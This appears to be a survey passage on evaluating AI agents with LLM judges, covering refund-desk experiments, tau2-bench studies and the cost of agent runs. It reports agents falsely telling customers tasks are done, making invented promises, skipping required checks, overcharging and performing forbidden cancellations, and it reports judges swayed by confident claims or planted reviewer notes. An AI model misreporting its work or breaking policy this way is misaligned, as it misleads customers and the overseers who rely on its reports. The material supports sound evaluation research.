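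Recall can also change when the agent stays the same. In October, Mohammadi repeated the test with the same model and a newer version of the software that runs it. The reply-only judge's recall on the four undetectable faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. A team that tracked only recall might have concluded that its judge had become much worse at finding skipped checks, even though it had never been able to find them.

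Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a much smaller model, was the most extreme case of the problem. As a step judge, it flagged 99% of the faulty runs, more than the larger model did, but it also flagged every clean run, and its paired discrimination was about zero.

#### What the false flags cost

Faulty runs make up three-quarters of this test but are probably much rarer in real use. If 50 of 1,000 runs were faulty, with the same mix of faults, the reply-only judge would flag about 31 faulty runs and 314 good ones at the rates Mohammadi measured, so only 9% of its flags would be correct.

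The step judge would flag about 43 faulty runs and no good ones. But 100 clean runs are too few to show that it never flags a good run. The 95% confidence interval for its false fail rate goes up to 3.6%. At that rate, it would also flag about 34 good runs, and only a little over half of its flags would be correct. A shop that wanted to block refunds automatically based on its verdicts would first have to test it on many more clean runs.

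#### The promises that the step judge accepted

The invented promise is the only one of the six faults that appears entirely in the reply, yet the step judge missed 41 of the 50 cases. In one run, the agent tells the customer it has also cancelled a subscription linked to the order. No subscription appears in any tool result. The judge went through all six steps, found that each followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

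The judge's prompt required the reply to assert only what the tool results support, and listed unsupported claims among the faults to look for. By a keyword count, 39 of the judge's 41 explanations for the missed promises discuss the reply, and 11 mention the invented sentence and accept it, so the judge did not simply ignore the reply.

The software drew each promise from a list of four sentences. The judge flagged the one about a €10 voucher all eight times it appeared, but flagged only one of the 42 replies containing the other three. The 18% in the table therefore mostly reflects how often the voucher came up. Four sentences are too few to estimate how well even this model would do on other false promises.

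Taking the majority of three verdicts tripled the cost and didn't help, because when one verdict was wrong, the other two usually were too. A separate judge for unsupported claims might do better, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

#### A checker made of eight rules

Mohammadi also wrote a conventional program that applies eight rules to the transcript, such as "no refund without a passed eligibility check". It caught every invented argument, skipped check, ignored result and early stop, and did not flag any clean runs. It missed every wrong tool and invented promise because no rule covers them.

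A ninth rule, requiring the script's exact order of steps, caught all 50 uses of a wrong tool. But when Mohammadi applied it to runs by a real agent, it flagged 27 of the 47 that the other eight rules had passed. In some of those runs the agent had only escalated more than once or looked up the customer twice, but in 17 it had escalated without the eligibility check that the procedure arguably requires. The music shop's expected paths had the same problem.

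### What the judge saw and what it had to do

The step judge had both more evidence and a different task than the other main judge. In October Mohammadi published predictions and then tested all four combinations of evidence and task. This time the test included the clean original of every faulty run, which made 141 clean runs.

| Evidence | Task | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, reply changed | Clean runs flagged |
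|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0.00 | 0.46 | 23% |
| Request and reply | Check each step | −0.01 | 0.49 | 16% |
| Whole transcript | Judge the reply | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Whole transcript | Check each step | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0% |

Changing the evidence made a larger difference than changing the task. Asking a judge to check steps it couldn't see did not help, as the proof requires. The −0.01 comes from one pair in which the model gave different verdicts on identical text. With the transcript, the judge no longer flagged any clean runs, whichever task it was given.

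Even with the transcript, what a judge reported depended on its instructions. The third judge had the transcript but was told to report a fault only if something in the reply justified it. It still flagged all 100 runs with a skipped check or an ignored result, but only 32 of the 50 with invented arguments and 6 of the 50 with the wrong tool, perhaps because those faults did the customer no harm. A tester who cares about such faults has to tell the judge explicitly to report them.

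None of the four judges checked promises well. The judge that had the transcript and had to assess the reply achieved the best paired discrimination on that fault, 0.26. The step judge scored 0.18, and the difference could be due to chance.

### Sixty runs by a real agent

The step judge looks clearly better so far, but the result depends on which faults an agent commits. Mohammadi had the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model run the refund desk itself in 60 cases. The eight-rule checker and a check of the end state found 13 bad runs, all of them early stops. Ten involved orders that the shop had already refunded, which the agent should always have escalated but never did.

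| | Reply-only judge | Step judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs flagged | 11 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| Other runs flagged | 18 of 47 | 4 of 47 |

The reply-only judge caught nearly twice as many bad runs as the step judge but raised many more false flags. Its J is about 0.46, against 0.38 for the step judge, but with only 13 bad runs, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. These runs also suited the reply-only judge, because an early stop usually shows in the reply. In the seven bad runs that the step judge passed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and gave an answer that read like a resolution. The early stops that Mohammadi's software had added all ended with a promise to get back to the customer, so the results on artificial faults did not reveal this weakness in the step judge.

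Some of the false flags may be correct, because the labels don't capture wrong tools or invented promises. In each of the four other runs that the step judge flagged, the agent had repeated a call, and the judge's instructions give looking up an order twice as an example of the wrong tool. The same model acted as agent and judge, which may have made the judge more lenient.

The real agent also differed from the script: in all 20 of its replies about a refund, it stated the amount it had actually refunded. In Mohammadi's artificial runs, an agent that refunds too much still reports the authorised amount, because the software doesn't change the reply. A real agent would probably state the larger sum. A judge that sees only the reply still couldn't detect the error without knowing the restocking fee, but the replies from the correct and faulty runs would differ, so the proof would no longer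 apply.

The proof holds for any model and any task in which the reply stays the same. The other figures come from one simulated desk and two small models from 2024, so they may not hold elsewhere. Current models may well be better at comparing a promise with the tool results. Each artificial run has exactly one fault, but in a real run one mistake often leads to another.

### Successes reached by breaking procedure

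Most of Mohammadi's undetectable faults matter only if real agents commit them. The clearest evidence that they do comes from benchmarks that score a run by its end state. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined runs that tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, had counted as successes. An LLM judge read the policy and the whole transcript, and checked whether the agent had obeyed the policy, followed the customer's wishes and answered their questions. It also checked whether the agent had described the policy, the data and its own actions truthfully. The table shows the success rates before and after removing the runs that failed any of these checks.

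| | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail tasks | 79% → 58% | 61% → 27% | 68% → 16% |
| Airline tasks | 60% → 44% | 48% → 30% | 40% → 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes therefore involved at least one violation. On retail tasks, Mistral's model ranked above Kimi before the correction and below it afterwards.

In one GPT-5 run, neither a reply-only judge nor a check of the end state would catch the agent's error. A customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delayed flight. The agent looked up the customer's profile, which listed a regular membership, but then transferred the case to a human colleague with a note describing the customer as a Gold member. The database was unchanged, as the benchmark required, and in its last message the agent said only that a transfer was under way. The false statement was in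 the arguments of a tool call, which neither the customer nor a reply-only judge would see. It could have led the colleague to pay compensation that wasn't due.

In another run, a customer agreed to pay $69 for an upgrade and Mistral's model charged $209. The customer got the upgrade they had asked for, so the end state was right. A judge can recognise the overcharge only if it has read the earlier message where the customer agreed to $69.

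The 27% to 78% figure is too high as an estimate of faults that are invisible in the reply. Many of the violations are false statements to the customer, such as a wrong baggage allowance or refund amount. A judge could catch some of these from the text if it had the policy and the data. A small misstatement also counts the same as a serious overcharge.

Some of the successes were artifacts of the simulation. In one, the simulated customer accepted a new booking and ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 had no chance to make the booking. This counted as a violation, although Cao and colleagues say the run arguably had the best customer service in the set. They reread all 131 airline runs the judge had flagged and confirmed 124. They don't report a similar check of the runs it passed, so the judge may also have missed some violations.

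#### Skipped checks on tau2-bench

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) looks specifically for skipped checks. In one example, a customer asks to cancel a reservation and says they made it that morning. The airline allows cancellations within 24 hours, so the agent should look up the booking time, but it cancels on the customer's word. If the customer is telling the truth, the end state is correct and the run passes.

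To find such cases, the researchers used code that an LLM had generated from the airline's policy. For every booking, change or cancellation, the code determines which facts the agent needed, then searches the earlier tool results for them. It accepts any look-up that supplies the fact, so the agent doesn't have to follow a set path. On about 400 runs that one of the researchers had labelled by hand, the code found every skipped check and raised no false alarms, but the team had chosen this version because it matched those labels best.

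Across six models, the agent skipped a required check but still reached the right end state in 8% to 17% of the runs that changed the database. The chat version of GPT-5 did this in 17 of 98 runs. Agents most often failed to check whether a new flight was still available. These cases are similar to Mohammadi's skipped check at full price, and the percentages are a better guide to how common that kind of fault is than Cao and colleagues' figures, at least on one set of 50 airline tasks.

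A broader definition gives a much higher rate. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) extracted every explicit rule from the agents' instructions and found that 48 of 58 perfect-scoring tau2-bench runs by an older Claude model (83%) broke at least one. The most common violation was sending the customer a message and making a tool call in the same turn, which few customers would mind. Using the same method, they also found seven instances in which OpenAI's o4-mini changed an account without first verifying the customer's identity. A shop would want to know about those, but a single violation rate would not distinguish them from hundreds of trivial ones.

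It can also be unclear whether a step breaks the rules. *Soteria* (2026) describes a tau2-bench run in which GPT-5.4-mini cancelled two reservations without checking whether the customer had already flown, and upgraded one to business class to make it eligible for cancellation. The run got full marks. *Soteria* counts both the missing check and the upgrade as violations. But full marks required the final database to match the expected one, so the task's designers may have intended the upgrade.

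A judge that sees only the last message cannot check most of the airline's rules. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides the policy into 43 requirements and finds that 29 can be checked only with the conversation or the results of earlier look-ups. The other 14 depend on the arguments of a tool call, which the last message may not repeat.

Testers can expose some skipped checks within black-box evaluation by changing the task. In Mohammadi's simulation, an agent that refunds the full price without checking reaches the right end state only when no restocking fee applies. Similarly, if some simulated customers lie about when they booked, an agent that believes them without checking will cancel reservations it should have kept, and testers can see the error in the database.

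## tau2-bench: agents that say the job is done, and judges that believe them

In many of the runs in the last section, the agent broke a rule but still left the database correct. Agents also fail more plainly, by leaving the database wrong and telling the customer that the job is done. These runs are easy to find in tau2-bench because it records what the agent said and scores what the agent changed. Two studies from 2026 used it to test whether LLM judges notice these failures.

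### Simulated customers, a policy and a database

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates help desks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. One model plays the agent. Another plays the customer, following written instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The agent has a written policy on matters such as when a customer may cancel a flight, and tools that read or change the company's records.

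| Domain | Tasks | The company's records | Who can change things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 115 | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | The agent |
| Airline | 50 | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations | The agent |
| Telecom | 114 | 5 plans, 9 lines, 4 customers | The agent and the customer |

In retail and airline tasks, software compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer particular facts. If the policy forbids what the customer wants, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that gives in fails.

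Telecom works differently. The customer has a simulated phone, with 30 tools for reading and changing its settings, and the agent has to talk the customer through steps such as turning off airplane mode. Barres and colleagues call this dual control. They build each task from small faults, each with a function that causes it, the tool calls that repair it and a check that the repair worked. A run passes if it passes all the checks, such as whether the phone is connected again.

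The simulated customer also makes mistakes, so a failed run is not always the agent's fault. Barres and colleagues put the customer's error rate at 40% in the retail tasks of the original tau-bench, including 12% with critical errors. In telecom, the rates were 16% and 6%, which they attribute to the phone's state limiting what the customer can do and report.

### Counting false successes

Laksh Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (June 2026) defines a false success as a mismatch between an agent's claim that it has finished and the state of the environment. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund is on its way to their card, but the database has no record of it. A crash or a refusal would alert someone, but after a false success the customer leaves satisfied, and nobody looks into the problem until the money fails to arrive.

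Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight families of models from tau2-bench's public leaderboard, of which 1,730 were scored as failures. Advani searched the agent's last message in each failed run for two sets of phrases. The first set has phrases used to claim completion ("successfully", "has been", "all set"). The second has phrases used to admit a problem, hand the customer to a person or ask permission to go on ("I cannot", "unable to", "shall I proceed"). Advani counted a failed run as a false success if its last message matched only the first set, an honest failure if it matched only the second, and ambiguous if it matched both or neither.

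| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

So about one run in ten in the airline and retail domains ended with a false success. The share of failures also varied between models, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that this reasoning tended to explain why the action should have worked rather than check whether it had.

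A person who read 200 of the failed runs agreed with the phrase search on 91.5% of them. But the search checks only the message and the benchmark's verdict. If an agent cancels a reservation that the policy forbids it to cancel and then truthfully reports the cancellation, the search counts a false success, because the run failed and the message claims completion. Some of Advani's cases are therefore probably accurate reports of actions the agent should not have taken.

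The low figure in telecom may come from dual control. A customer whose phone still has no signal can tell the agent so, which makes a false claim of success hard to sustain. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because tau2-bench has one dual-control domain and it produced only 15 false successes.

#### The same failure without a closing message

Advani also examined AppWorld, a set of tasks in which coding agents operate simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. These agents end by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, so no phrase search is necessary. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success" when they finished, and Advani left them out. The other two produced 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, which was "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%).

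That share depends on what counts as a failure. The same two designs also produced 1,042 runs that stopped without recording a status. If all of those failed too, false successes made up 49% of the failures. The agents ran on old models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so the figure is weak evidence about current coding agents.

### Five judges, none far above chance

Advani tested whether judges detect false successes, using a sample of 295 tau2-bench runs with roughly equal numbers of false successes, true successes and honest failures. Five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) judged whether the agent had completed the customer's task and rated their confidence.

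The standard prompt gave these judges the whole transcript, including the tool calls and their results, so a black-box view of only the final response cannot explain what they missed. Of four other prompts, one removed the agent's last message, one removed everything the agent had said to the customer, one added a checklist, and one told the judge to go through the run turn by turn. Three of the judges were also given a version with the benchmark's own description of the task, including the actions it expected.

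Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose we pick one false success and one true success at random. If *s* is the judge's score for how likely a run is to have failed, then

AUROC = P(*s* of the false success > *s* of the true success) + ½ P(the two scores are equal).

A perfect judge gets 1, and a judge that guesses gets 0.5.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
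|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| No last message | 0.521 | **0.640** | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| No agent messages | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| With task description | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |

No result exceeds 0.65. With about 100 runs of each kind, chance moves these figures by roughly 0.08 either way, so most of the differences between prompts may be noise. All five judges are old models by the standards of December 2026.

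#### How much the confident language explains

Advani attributes the misses to the agents' wording. GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.5 and Llama rated runs as less likely to have failed when the agent ended confidently than when it admitted a problem. The gap was 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Removing all of the agent's messages raised Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.576 to 0.605, and Llama did worse without them, so the agent's wording can't be the whole explanation. These judges evidently also had trouble telling from the tool results whether the right changes had taken place.

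The judges may have disagreed with the benchmark partly because of the question they were asked. They had to decide whether the agent had completed the customer's task, and the prompts that Advani prints don't include the company's policy. If an agent grants a cancellation that the policy forbids, it has done what the customer asked, so a judge could reasonably answer yes even though the benchmark would fail the run.

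The AppWorld test of judges is less informative. The judges saw only the list of calls the agent had made to the apps, sometimes with the task. The best AUROC was 0.54, but it measures how well a judge separates false successes from honest failures, and all 200 runs in the sample had failed. A judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time, with the same confidence, would have scored 0.5.

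### Classifiers that count words

Advani then trained simple text classifiers on labeled runs. They count the words and word pairs in a run, give more weight to those that are rare across all runs, and learn which ones are associated with false success. On tau2-bench tasks not in the training data, two classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.85. They take about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for an LLM judge.

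Advani also reports that a classifier that flags 10% of runs finds 72% of the false successes, while the best judge finds 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The share of false successes that a method finds must equal

share of runs flagged × share of flags that are correct / share of runs that are false successes.

Half of the classifier's flags were correct, so about 7% of its test runs were false successes (0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72). The judge was correct on 58% of its flags, which implies that about 45% of its runs were false successes (0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13). With that many false successes, even a perfect judge that flagged only 10% of the runs could find at most 22% of them. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.83 is better evidence that the classifiers performed better.

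#### Shared vocabulary

A more basic objection is that the labels and the classifiers use the same words. Advani labelled false successes by searching for phrases such as "has been processed", so a classifier that reads the same message could score well just by relearning the search. Advani tried three controls:

- Removing the classifier's 30 most useful words and word pairs lowered its AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939.
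- Training on the whole transcript without the last message gave 0.924.
- On AppWorld, where the labels come from a database field and the classifier sees only the list of calls, AUROC was 0.95.

These controls rule out only the simplest version of the objection. In the first two, the same tasks could appear in both the training and the test data, which makes classification easier. Deleting words also doesn't change how the runs end. By definition, no false success ends with a refusal, but many true successes do, because refusing is often the right response. A classifier can therefore do much better by separating runs about refusals from runs about completed actions. A stricter test would compare false successes only with true successes that end in equally confident language. The AppWorld control avoids shared words, but it separates false successes from honest failures, which is a different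 task.

The classifiers also do worse outside the domain they were trained on. One trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised this to between 0.79 and 0.83. Advani recommends using the classifiers to choose which runs a person should check, and checking the environment directly where mistakes would have serious consequences.

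### A judge that agrees with itself

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) asked what happens when a company uses a judge in place of the database score. Im had agents using GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both from 2025, attempt each of 90 airline and retail tasks from tau2-bench 24 times, for a total of 2,160 runs.

In one run, a customer asks the airline's agent for a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. The agent cancels the reservation anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The run fails on its database score, but the LLM judge passes it.

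GPT-4.1 mini judged every run twice from the run's messages, tool calls and tool results. It gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of runs, but its overall verdict agreed with the database score on only 56.2%.

A measurement is reliable to the degree that repeating it gives the same result, and valid to the degree that it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too little is reliable, but its readings are wrong. Repeating a judge's verdict tests only its reliability.

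Im's judge was almost certain to be reliable, in the sense of agreeing with itself, because it passed about 96% of all runs. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the database score failed, and failed only 17 of those that the database score passed. A program that passed every run without reading it would agree with itself 100% of the time. It would also agree with the database score 53.4% of the time, almost as often as the judge did. Because the judge's Youden's J is only 0.06, the correction formula from the music shop section would multiply any error in its pass rate by about 16.

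#### What two people found

The database score can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 runs without seeing any of the automatic verdicts. For each run, they judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. They agreed on whether the request was handled correctly in 84% of runs, but on policy compliance in only 65%, which rose to 74% after they met to clarify the criterion. They then settled their remaining disagreements together.

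Im also tested a one-rule check, which compares whether the task calls for any database change with whether the agent made one. It needs no language model, but someone has to specify for each task whether a change is due.

The table compares each method with the two people's labels. The first three columns are based on whether the agent handled the request correctly, weighted so that the 120 runs represent all 2,160. Im reports each kind of error as a share of all runs, but the table shows them as shares of bad runs (43% of the total) and good runs (57%).

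| Method | Agreement with people | False pass rate | False fail rate | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database score | 82% | 16% | 20% | 0 | 9 |
| One-rule check | 77% | 50% | 3% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 89% | 2% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 62% | 89% | 0% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 77% | 9% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 62% | 79% | 8% | 10 | 3 |
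| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 30% | 23% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58% | 0% | 74% | 0 | 40 |

All the judges in this table read the complete transcript. Im had shortened long transcripts in the main experiment, then repeated the test on the labelled runs with the full text in case the cuts had removed something the judge needed. Using the full text made almost no difference. GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11 forbidden changes with the shortened text and 10 with the full text.

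The policy made no clear difference to the two older judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, went from the best judge to the worst when given the policy. It caught every forbidden change but also marked as failures 40 of the 55 runs in which the people found nothing wrong. Im concludes that the policy made this judge stricter without making it better at telling good runs from bad ones.

A likely reason is that a strict reader can find a broken rule, often a trivial one, in most successful runs. Sharma and colleagues did so with an older Claude model's successful runs. A judge that fails a run for any violation would fail most good runs, so the tester would have to tell it which rules matter enough to fail a run.

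#### Why the one-rule check looks so good

The one-rule check caught all 11 forbidden changes, but the way I selected these runs guaranteed that result. I chose runs that included a change the task didn't call for, which is what the check flags. It can't detect when an agent makes a required change incorrectly, such as by refunding the wrong amount.

A fairer test uses all 53 runs in which the people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. The check caught 24 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the database score caught 40. The check is still useful because it costs almost nothing and rarely fails a good run. No judge did significantly better than the check at telling whether the agent had handled the request correctly.

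None of the methods was much use for assessing policy compliance. Answering "compliant" every time would have matched the human labels in 69% of runs, and no method in the table did better. The question itself may be part of the difficulty, since the two human labelers often disagreed on the answer.

### How newer judges do

Most of the judges in these two studies are at least a year old. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on about 3,700 tau2-bench runs. When the judge saw the whole transcript and the customer's goal, and assessed whether the agent had solved the problem within the policy, its AUROC was 0.73. Of the runs it accepted, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of all runs. The AUROC is better than Advani's 0.64, but Advani's judges had to pick out false successes, while the *GAUGE* sample also contained honest failures,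 which are easier to spot.

Bodhwani and colleagues also had models rate how satisfying each conversation would feel to the customer, without showing them the tool calls or the task. The AUROC fell to 0.49. The missing evidence probably explains much of the drop, though the models were also answering a different question. Human raters did no better. In a sample of 150 conversations, 57.5% of those they found satisfying had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample.

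A judge with modest accuracy can still rank agents that differ greatly. Across 25 agent versions, the judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by database score. But when two agents' success rates were less than ten percentage points apart, the judge ranked the worse one higher in 31% of pairs. A company makes this kind of close comparison when it decides whether to replace its agent with a slightly improved version.

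*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested four judges on tau-bench runs by two older agents. The judges were the more recent GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, along with Gemini 3.5 Flash and the older GPT-5 mini. All four had the policy and the full conversation, including tool calls and results. The agents' database scores differed by nine points, but one judge ranked the lower-scoring agent higher because it penalised a procedural habit that the database score ignores. GPT-5.6 Sol may have done something similar in Im's test.

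Li also tested judges on code, using 250 real software issues. The judges saw the issue and the agent's changes to the code, but not the results of the software tests that decided whether the changes worked. For a typical agent, GPT-6 Sol passed 40% of failed attempts, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each passed about 66%. The judges tended to pass more of the failed attempts by agents with higher success rates, with a correlation of 0.82 across 35 agents after allowing for differences between issues. A judge that is accurate enough for one agent may therefore be too lenient with a better one.

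In a randomised test, Li found that showing the judge the agent's final message did not make it more likely to pass failed code, which counts against Advani's explanation. Li's judges may be less easily swayed by confident language, or such language may matter less when the judge can read the code.

Side effects remain hard to detect. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested GPT-5.6, a Claude Opus model and other judges on runs by web agents. The judges scored only 27% to 34% on side effects using F1, a measure that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases found. These figures are rough because the sample contained 19 cases.

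*SkillForgeBench* (2026) shows that a judge can be both reliable and valid. GPT-5.5, running inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex, marked agents' work against a rubric. In 941 decisions on 50 tasks, it disagreed with people 3.6% of the time and with a second run of itself 3.3% of the time. With a rubric, the judge answers narrower questions than whether the whole job was done.

### Letting the judge inspect the environment

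Another remedy is to give the judge its own tools. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines this kind of judge as one that carries out explicit checks and bases its verdict on the results. It might, for example, query a database, open a file or look up a source to check the agent's claims, rather than rely on how plausible they sound.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. It has 516 runs on 155 tasks that involve searching the web, changing files and databases, and editing office documents. For the files, databases and documents, software repeats the agent's actions in a fresh environment so that the judge can examine the result. The paper compares the F1 scores of the same models with and without tools.

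| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | not tested |

Tools added about 13 points for both models, which put DeepSeek-V3.2 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools. GPT-5 mini gained most on presentations (from 45 to 76) and least on databases (from 65.5 to 67.3). Letting the judge make more checks helped, but increasing its reasoning effort did not reliably help.

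A judge with an F1 of 67.3 on the database part of AJ-Bench does hardly better than one that passes every run. About half of the runs in the file and database parts are good. If exactly half are good, a judge that passes everything gets an F1 of 67, because it passes all the good runs and half of its passes are correct.

Tools can also make a judge worse. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) recorded people doing pairs of similar computer tasks, then swapped the instructions to create runs that look competent but do the wrong thing. In one recording, the person draws a pentagon instead of the requested triangle, and the rest goes smoothly. Some judges could use tools to search the record of screenshots and actions, but none could inspect the finished work. With tools, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy rose from 68.6% to 80.9%, while that of the smaller Qwen 3.6 27B fell from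 77.6% to 70.4%.

Even a judge that finds the right evidence may not rely on it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges access to the environment and added one false sentence saying that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the run anyway. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, including parts of AJ-Bench, the false sentence reversed up to 40% of previously correct verdicts.

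An agent's claim of success is also a confident statement in the judge's prompt, but it probably influences the judge less than such a note. Brown and colleagues found that the false sentence had about half the effect when they placed it among the agent's own messages. On four of the five sets of tasks, false claims of success also misled judges less often than false claims of failure. Testers can avoid the larger effect by keeping earlier reviewers' opinions out of the prompt.

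When the right end state is known in advance, ordinary code still checks it more accurately than an LLM judge. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared an LLM judge with programs that read the exact state of an application after the run. The programs agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while the judge agreed on 95. The judge worked from the record of the run, and some failed attempts look almost right on screen. Wang and colleagues list changes that never appear on screen as one reason judges also fail successful runs on phones.

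On tau2-bench, a judge with the airline's look-up tools could open the customer's reservation and see that a promised refund is missing. The forbidden cancellation in Im's example would be harder to catch, because the look-up would show that the agent did what it said. To recognise the mistake, the judge would also need the policy and the reservation details from before the agent changed them. A skipped check that happened to do no harm, like some of those at Mohammadi's refund desk, would leave no sign in the database.

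## Long agent runs: the time, money and repetition that a stable score needs

The tau2-bench studies of judges drew on thousands of agent runs, many from a public leaderboard. A tester with a new agent has to produce the runs first. Each run adds one pass or fail to the score and may take ten minutes or several hours.

### Why a run takes so long

In the agent loop, the harness can't make the next model call until the last tool has returned its result, because that result is part of the next call's input. The steps therefore add up:

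run time = sum over all steps of (model time + tool time)

An agent that takes 40 steps of 15 seconds each needs ten minutes, and extra machines don't shorten the run. The judge can't start until the agent gives its final response, so if the agent goes wrong at step three, the tester still pays for the other 37 steps.

Ten minutes is a realistic length for a run. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, gives run times for Terminal-Bench 2.0, the earlier version of the command-line tasks mentioned above. The median was 8.9 minutes with a basic harness called Terminus-2, and 5.5 and 5.7 minutes with two other harnesses.

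Cost can rise faster than the number of steps because the harness sends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If each step adds *m* tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the model processes about *m* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over a run of *n* steps. At 1,000 tokens per step, that is 820,000 tokens for a 40-step run and about five million for a 100-step run. Many providers charge less for text the model has already processed, which reduces the extra cost.

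### Six open models on an engineering exam

In November 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, described a test of this kind. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) evaluated six open models, including Tencent's Hy4 and Thinking Machines' Inkling-2-Mini, on Google's Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, a large and partly hidden set of engineering tasks.

In benchmarks like this, each task comes in a container, an isolated environment that holds a whole project and sometimes several running applications. The model makes tens or hundreds of tool calls through the harness, and grading may need another container as well as an LLM judge. Rogge notes that this usually requires a powerful workstation, accounts with several providers and a laptop that stays awake for a day. Hugging Face instead ran everything from the containers to transcript storage on its own servers,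 and used harnesses not designed for the benchmark.

Hugging Face's earlier *Is it agentic enough?* (2026) measured how well agents could use one of the company's software libraries. It divided the work among machines by making every combination of model, library version and task a separate job, so the jobs could run at the same time on identical hardware. The software also flagged runs in which the model had produced no text, tool calls or answer, since these would otherwise look like ordinary failures. A model that finished only the quick tasks would look fast on average, so the report lets readers compare models on the tasks they all completed.

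Many runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench and excluded the trials that had ended in a provider outage, a login error, a crashed container or a similar fault, which were about 27% of the total. At that rate, a tester who wants 200 usable runs has to start about 274. The tester also has to decide which crashes to exclude. If an agent fills the container's memory and crashes it, excluding the run makes the agent look better than it is.

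### What large comparisons cost

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, science, web browsing and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. If each run took ten minutes, running them one after another would take about 150 days. The team spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours.

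Testing a single agent costs less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost at roughly $800 in model fees for the benchmarks it selected from the leaderboard. A team that tested every weekly release this way would spend over $40,000 a year.

A newer comparison cost less per run, though each run used far more tokens. Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1* describes a November 2026 test by a company that supplies environments for agents. The test paired each of 22 harness configurations with each of five models and ran every pair four times on 62 command-line tasks, for 27,280 runs in total. The runs used 83 billion tokens, or about three million each, compared with about 115,000 per run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

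Averaged over the five models, a run cost $0.56 with the cheapest harness and about $0.90 with the most expensive, which suggests a total of $15,000 to $25,000. Differences between the models accounted for 93% of the variation in cost on a logarithmic scale. But for any given model, the most expensive harness cost 1.8 to 5 times as much as the cheapest.

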